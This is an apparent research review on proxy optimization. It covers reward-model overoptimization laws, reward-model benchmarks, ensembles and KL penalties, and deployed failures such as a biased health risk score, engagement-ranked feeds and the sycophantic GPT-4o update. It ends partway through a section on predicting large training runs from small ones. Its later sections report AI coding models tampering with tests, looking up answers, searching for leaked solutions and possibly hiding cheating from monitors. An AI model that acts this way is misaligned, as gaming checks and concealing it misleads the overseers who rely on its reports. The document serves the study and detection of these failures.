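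The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$ nats.

| Answers generated | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
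| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near its top, so 80 answers give 93% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 do no better. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early, and saves a lot of computation. The gain would disappear only at a divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences with much less computation. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

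Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell, and its peak was higher, because $\beta$ decreased smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

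A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered more than policy size. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to fall from it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score instead.

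Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, if longer answers were better in those comparisons, the reward model might learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after it stops helping.

Some developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods degrade in a similar way at high KL divergences.

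### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the limit the developer sets on how far the policy can move.

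They derive this from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. The original policy chooses without regard to reward. Whatever the developer does with the comparisons, the average gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

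The budget $K$ limits the gain because good answers are rare. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it uses about $\log n$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that no other way of using the budget can achieve a larger gain.

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing any answer outside the comparisons gives only an average reward because the data contain no information about it. A developer can therefore do no better than the best of the $2pM$ relevant answers, which is worth at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

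They show that the bound is nearly achievable by picking $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives the full ranking. Choosing the best relevant answer then yields a gain of the same form, with $\sqrt{M}$ in place of $M$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ for large $M$. They prove a similar result for a noisy judge.

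The two limits meet when $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, which is therefore the suggested budget. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If $p$ is 0.01 and a developer has 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 8.7 nats and the gain can't exceed $4.2\sigma$. With 3 million comparisons, the limit rises to 11 nats and the gain can't exceed $4.7\sigma$. Nobody knows $p$ for real prompts, so the formula can't give the right budget from scratch. It does suggest how to adjust a budget that already works, because ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats whatever $p$ is, provided $pM$ is large.

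In this model, the gain levels off but doesn't have to fall. If the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, optimizing harder never lowers the average gold reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from a flaw that this ideal proxy lacks, such as a reward model's confident predictions about unfamiliar answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data. Their gold reward was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any $n$.

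With error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 97% to 99%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 80%, and a straight line in $M$ only 57%. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit was slightly worse, at 95% to 96%. The square root is less certain than the logarithm, because plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ was significantly better for the two larger ones with error-free labels. On either curve, returns diminish quickly. The largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ was only 40% higher.

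The experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts, because every prompt came with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a real developer can't do, so they didn't test whether setting $K$ to $\log(pM)$ would have found it. They didn't train any policies either. Besides best-of-n, they used a method that imitates reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers.

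### Does accuracy on test pairs predict a good policy?

Developers without a gold score usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning its decision accuracy on test pairs of answers.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how people judge the language model trained with it. They had nine reward models pick better and worse answers to the same 8,000 prompts, and used DPO to train a copy of one language model on each set of choices. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes. Of 12 metrics, accuracy on answer pairs labelled by Arena visitors best predicted the trained models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the votes.

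Accuracy in a reward model's weakest category predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness anywhere. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters. These results come from only nine reward models and one training method, DPO. It used a fixed set of answers here, so the policy had less opportunity to find new errors in the reward model than it would have in reinforcement learning.

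Later work found that the method of optimization matters a lot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each model chose the best of 16 answers.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the benchmark was much less informative. Low scores did indicate poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models failed to improve the policy at all because they were built from a different language model than the policy was. They therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model, rather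 than download the reward model itself.

A theoretical result helps explain why best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, training gets little signal, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly.

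*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold.

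To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They made one of the six by shrinking the differences in true reward between answers while keeping the answers in the same order. This reward model had perfect accuracy, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

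One of the six reward models was artificial, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect proxies and could start to fall. Another experiment used reward models that other groups had released. Training against the one with the highest variance raised its score the most, but that model was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much. The best reward model depended on the policy, which Malik and colleagues also found.

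Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models, but it doesn't show how far a good one can be optimized before the true quantity falls. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how policies overoptimize against them.

Better test pairs narrow this gap. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured overoptimization in 14 reward models for mathematics. They divided the area between each reward model's best-of-n curve and the true curve by the area under the true curve. Measuring this for one reward model took over 500,000 generated answers, so they looked for a smaller test that would predict the result.

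The mathematics part of RewardBench pairs a correct solution by a person with an incorrect one by a language model. The accuracy of the 14 reward models on pairs of this kind explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimization. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407 for step-by-step solutions by a model, so a reward model could score well from style alone. When Kim and colleagues instead compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a random mix of models, and required every correct one to score above every incorrect one, accuracy explained 94% of the variation. Both percentages are for one of the two policies they tested, but the pattern was similar for the other. They warn against tuning a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization, because the designs that predicted it best weren't always the best at predicting the results of reinforcement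 learning.

### Ensembles, pessimism and KL penalties

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with groups of five. They trained all five on the same comparisons, but with different random starting values and the data in a different order. One pessimistic rule uses the lowest of the five scores. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

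$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give a second answer 2.8 points. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.8. But its lowest score is 2, and its penalized score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1, so the second answer ranks higher under both pessimistic rules.

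Coste and colleagues measured the results with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They saw no overoptimization with either pessimistic rule in best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

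Ensembles did less well with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each version. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different versions scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time.

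Ensembles drawn from different versions worked better than ensembles drawn from one, and both worked better than single reward models. Still, some errors survived because every member made them, so disagreement between members couldn't reveal them. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. A likely reason these results differ from Coste and colleagues' is that human comparisons contain misleading patterns, such as a link between length and quality, which every reward model learns.

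Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which the reward models share most of their network or the developer averages their parameters into one model.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the gold score settle earlier but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence. In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that penalties and ensembles complement each other, since a penalty limits how far the policy moves and an ensemble makes the scores more reliable over that distance. Neither helps much if all the reward models share a large error close to the policy's starting point, and a penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy's KL divergence from that point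 small if the errors are heavy-tailed.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The predicted gain also can't hold for very large $k$, because each round would then cover a very short distance, where the formula fails.

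### The gold reward is also a model

The main limit of the gold-reward design is that it measures how well one model imitates another. Gao and colleagues illustrate their results with a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold reward rated this wrong answer above the right one, an error that looks like a recovery on the gold curve.

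The gold and proxy models may share errors, especially if they were trained on similar text. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model selected outputs, reward models built from the same pretrained model overrated those outputs compared with reward models built from other versions. A gold model that shares the proxy's errors would make optimization look safer than it is. The design also leaves out any gap between what the judges prefer and what they really want, and that gap has caused problems in deployed systems.

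Mathematics allows a partial check on gold reward models, because answers are either right or wrong. Kim and colleagues measured overoptimization once with a gold reward model and once with actual correctness, and largely the same benchmark designs came out best both times. This is encouraging for mathematics, but it doesn't show that a gold model is a good substitute for human judgments of advice or essays.

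Even an accurate gold score can miss a problem if it reduces everything to one number. *CriticHack* (2026) describes cases in robot training where the task success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. The researchers could see both because they read them directly from the simulator. A test for only a fall in the overall score would have missed the increase in that failure.

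## What happened when deployed systems were trained on convenient signals?

Companies with deployed products don't have the "true" score that researchers can look up in a gold-reward experiment. They usually discover that a proxy has failed when somebody measures the target separately or when users complain. The four best-documented cases concern a health risk score, a social media feed, a chatbot and models that write code.

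### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used commercial product.

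The target was how much care a patient would need. The algorithm's label, meaning the recorded outcome that it learned to predict, was how much the patient would cost in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective for patients at a large academic hospital, together with their medical records and insurance claims. Outsiders rarely get all of this for a commercial product. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who had the same risk scores. If a score $R$ is equally faithful to an outcome $Y$ in both groups, then

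$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

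Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include trouble getting to a clinic, discrimination and distrust of doctors. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but even perfect cost predictions would have underestimated Black patients' needs. Cost was a biased measure of need before any optimization began, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain the error, and a better-trained model would have reproduced it more exactly.

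*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. A check on all patients together probably would have, because sicker patients do cost more on average. A comparison between groups could reveal the problem without any new theory, but it needed a measure of health that didn't come from spending.

To estimate how many patients the error affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score with no gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation removed the gap completely, which no actual label did. They also trained three algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients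 each one scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, even though all three labels look defensible and each algorithm also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well.

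Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication the label was still being tested, and they hoped to build it into a later version.

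The new label is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often may have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed, so a count of conditions could still understate their needs. The audit didn't test the programme's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help.

### Engagement in place of user benefit

Social media companies can record engagement more easily than whether a post was worth someone's time. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, reposting it or lingering on it for two minutes.

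Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

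Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Participants said they wanted to see the selected tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the selected political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm, which ranked tweets by engagement, made people spend more time on the site.

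Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side.

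People's stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy for what benefits them, or at least for what benefits society. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. The study also didn't measure lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

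To find which kind of engagement causes the problem, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Each person's ranking of the values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted from those accounts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

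People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies didn't, probably because people often reply in order to disagree. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the total score if every other kind of engagement had the same weight as a like. If so, the algorithm learns mostly from arguments and shows people more posts that they are likely to argue with. The evidence about replies is limited, since the study recorded only 961 engagements with labelled values, from 149 people, and didn't test the explanation by experiment. If the explanation is right, though, X could improve the proxy by changing one weight, without surveying anyone.

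Neither study changed a live feed. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe stated preferences. Engagement remains the main basis for ranking.

### Thumbs-up clicks in place of helpfulness

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed its system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

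OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to a second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the weighted combination of reward signals that OpenAI uses in training. This signal is informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

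Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to support their unease. OpenAI based its decision on the positive signals from users, and later said the decision was wrong.

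The live comparison was also a weaker check than it seemed. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people should do well on a test that counts approval. Good results were evidence that training had raised approval, but they couldn't show whether approval was still a good proxy for helpfulness. The testers' vague impression deserved more weight because they were using a different standard.

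OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give its testers' judgment more weight. It also planned to base feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

This is the clearest case here of a useful measurement becoming a harmful objective, but also the least quantified. OpenAI published no figure for how much sycophancy had increased. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it called its account of the causes an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect.

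### Passing tests in place of correct code

Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on problems from real software projects. The model gets a copy of the project and a description of a bug, and it earns a reward if its solution passes hidden tests. The developers want a correct repair, but a model can also pass through what researchers call reward hacking: altering the tests, writing code that works only for the tested inputs, or finding a copy of the answer.

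Little of this training is open to outsiders, so most of the evidence comes from finished models. The evaluation organisation METR gave models programming and AI research tasks and found that some tampered with the scoring or looked up the reference answer (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). METR's scores don't feed back into training, so the models gained nothing by cheating. METR takes this as evidence that they learned the habit in training, when cheating did earn a reward.

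OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task in that set o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on the second set because the model could read the whole scoring program. But those tasks may also have been harder, and the software that let the model act differed between the two sets.

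Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the cheating. After one run in which o3 cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference over 20 runs. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

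Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, examined reward hacking in the company's own reinforcement learning. It reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to broader misaligned behaviour. A later experiment, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), adapts two of that study's set-ups. In one, the model's instructions describe the loopholes. In the other, the model first trains on synthetic documents that contain facts about the testing environment. Both make hacking easier to study, but neither can show how often a model would discover a loophole without help.

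A comparison between two related DeepSeek models is also suggestive. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of reward hacking, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

Newer evidence indicates that closing loopholes doesn't stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, but blocked the internet and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly all of the models searched for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and they searched more on harder tasks. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was a search that made sense for the task.

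Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked answers. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study didn't test it by varying how the models were trained. The study also counted attempts rather than successes, and some of the counted actions, such as listing installed software, can be innocent. It included no OpenAI models.

### Catching a model that games its tests

METR looked for cheating by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having a second language model read records of what the tested model had done. It tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older model. Both methods found the same two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the inspection of high scores alone found one more. Five cases are too few to estimate how many both methods missed, but METR warns that its cheating rates may be significant underestimates.

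A developer can avoid some of this investigation by keeping a second, stricter set of tests out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* rewards the model with a leaky evaluator and uses a strict one only for auditing. If 80% of solutions pass the leaky evaluator and 55% pass the strict one, at least 25% were rewarded despite failing the strict one. Some of these may be honest mistakes that the leaky evaluator missed, so someone still has to read a sample.

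Automatic detectors have become much cheaper. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on a public collection of runs, many of them by models that researchers had told to cheat. It caught 83% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. A large language model acting as judge caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate and cost roughly ten thousand times as much.

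With those figures, most alarms are false when cheating is rare. If 7 in 1,000 runs were hacks, the rate METR found for o3 on its larger set of tasks, the detector would catch about six of them but also flag about 50 legitimate runs. Only about one in ten flagged runs would be a hack. This is why METR used its methods only to choose which runs people should read.

Detectors also depend on what the model writes about its own reasoning. In the larger collection, language-model judges caught 62% of hacks when they could read the reasoning and 44% when they could see only the actions. The small detector's catch rate fell from 83% to 9% without the reasoning, and when Belenky and colleagues retrained it on actions alone, the rate rose only to 23%.

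If developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the monitor's verdict becomes another proxy to optimize, and the model may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then fix the scoring. Some groups that build coding environments now remove leftover answers and hidden tests, but Gui's results suggest that models trained on the older environments will keep looking for them.

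### How often does this happen?

By late 2026, the leading models differed widely on tests for reward hacking. The safety company Gray Swan runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with repeated attempts at each scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

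Such rates depend heavily on what counts as cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but it differs from tampering with a test, so Gray Swan's percentages aren't comparable with METR's.

The wording of instructions can also affect how often a model appears to hack. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which an Astra model was supposed to demonstrate its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Much of the first result, which could be reported as a 100% hacking rate, apparently came from an ambiguous instruction. Ambiguity can't explain every case, however, because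 METR's reminders not to cheat had almost no effect on o3.

Even repeated attempts by one model may not be independent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten word games in a row with a hidden way to see the solution. Models often needed several games to discover it, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again. Part of that increase may arise because the models that cheat once are those most inclined to cheat. Either way, ten games by a model that has found the loophole do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that anyone publishing a rate state what counts as one case, how many independent runs there were, whether the model could see the scoring, who decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

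A hacking rate is calculated over a known number of runs, but nobody knows how many proxies are in use or how many have failed. The four cases became known because someone noticed a gap between the proxy and its target, had the data to measure it and was willing to publish. A hospital whose risk score works well has little reason to write a paper about it, and a company whose chatbot has become worse may never find out. Case reports can therefore show that a type of failure occurs, and good ones can trace how it happens. To estimate how often proxies fail, researchers would have to choose a set of proxies in advance and measure each one against its target, including those nobody suspects.

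## Do small training runs predict the results of large ones?

Researchers have done something close to this for small training runs by testing every dataset in a fixed list on both small and large models.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so its developer can usually train it only once. The developer therefore has to choose the training text, network design and settings in advance, mostly by trying them on small models. The computation a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a run with a tenth of each needs about a hundredth of the computation.

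A choice made using small models carries over to large ones if the options rank in the same order at both sizes. Suppose dataset A beats dataset B by 0.05 nats of loss on a small model. Both losses fall as the model grows, but if B's falls by 0.08 nats more than A's, B wins at the large size. In general, the order reverses when the loser's extra improvement exceeds the winner's original lead (Wang and Kanamori, 2026, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*). Repeating the small runs gives a better estimate of the lead, but no information about the extra improvement. König and colleagues therefore argue that small runs alone can never establish that their results carry over, so checking requires training larger models.

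Small runs sometimes predict the results of large ones well. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. Predictions fail more often when the data or other parts of the training recipe change along with scale, as happens when someone is choosing between datasets.

### Ranking datasets with small models

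*DataDecide* trained models on 25 collections of text that differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. It used 14 model sizes, from 4 million parameters to the target size of 1 billion, with three random seeds and 100 tokens of text per parameter.

Ranking the collections by the results of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order, leaving about 60 wrong. Each of these small runs uses about 2% as much compute as a billion-parameter run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by roughly the same amount. For the same compute, finished runs of small models and unfinished runs of larger ones predicted the order similarly well.

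The ten benchmarks that make up the target score differed widely in how predictable they were. Small models could predict the order of the target runs on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than those runs used. Predicting the order on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, took far more compute. SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. Predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were better than guessing only when they were based on partly trained billion-parameter models.

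Benchmark results are easier to predict when models trained on different datasets score far apart and repeated runs give similar scores. For some datasets, scores varied between runs of billion-parameter models with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, enough to hide a one-point difference between datasets.

A developer can get a clearer signal from a small model by recording the probability it gives to the correct answer, instead of whether it ranks that answer first. If that probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model has improved but its accuracy score hasn't changed. With this measure, predictions made using 0.01% of the target's compute were more than 80% accurate for five benchmarks, including two programming benchmarks that small models otherwise fail. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance. As the small runs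 approached the target's size, plain accuracy became the better predictor.

Ranking at one size can't foresee that one dataset will overtake another. A scaling law, a formula fitted to results at several sizes, might. The main version in *DataDecide* fits the loss at compute $C$ as

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

and then uses a second curve to convert loss into accuracy. The researchers tried eight methods of this kind, and none made better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute. They infer that overtaking is fairly rare, though many of the trend lines they observed did cross, and it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

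Errors in the fitted law may also cancel out its advantage. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to independent samples of small runs. The fits agreed near the data but gave very different values for $E$, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The further a law is extrapolated, the more its prediction depends on $E$.

Small models also seem to have a minimum useful size. *Olmix* (2026) compared training mixtures with different proportions of each kind of text. When models with at least 15 million parameters were used to rank the mixtures, the rank correlation with billion-parameter models was about 0.89. With 1-million-parameter models, the correlation was only 0.73.

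### How the learning rate can change the winner

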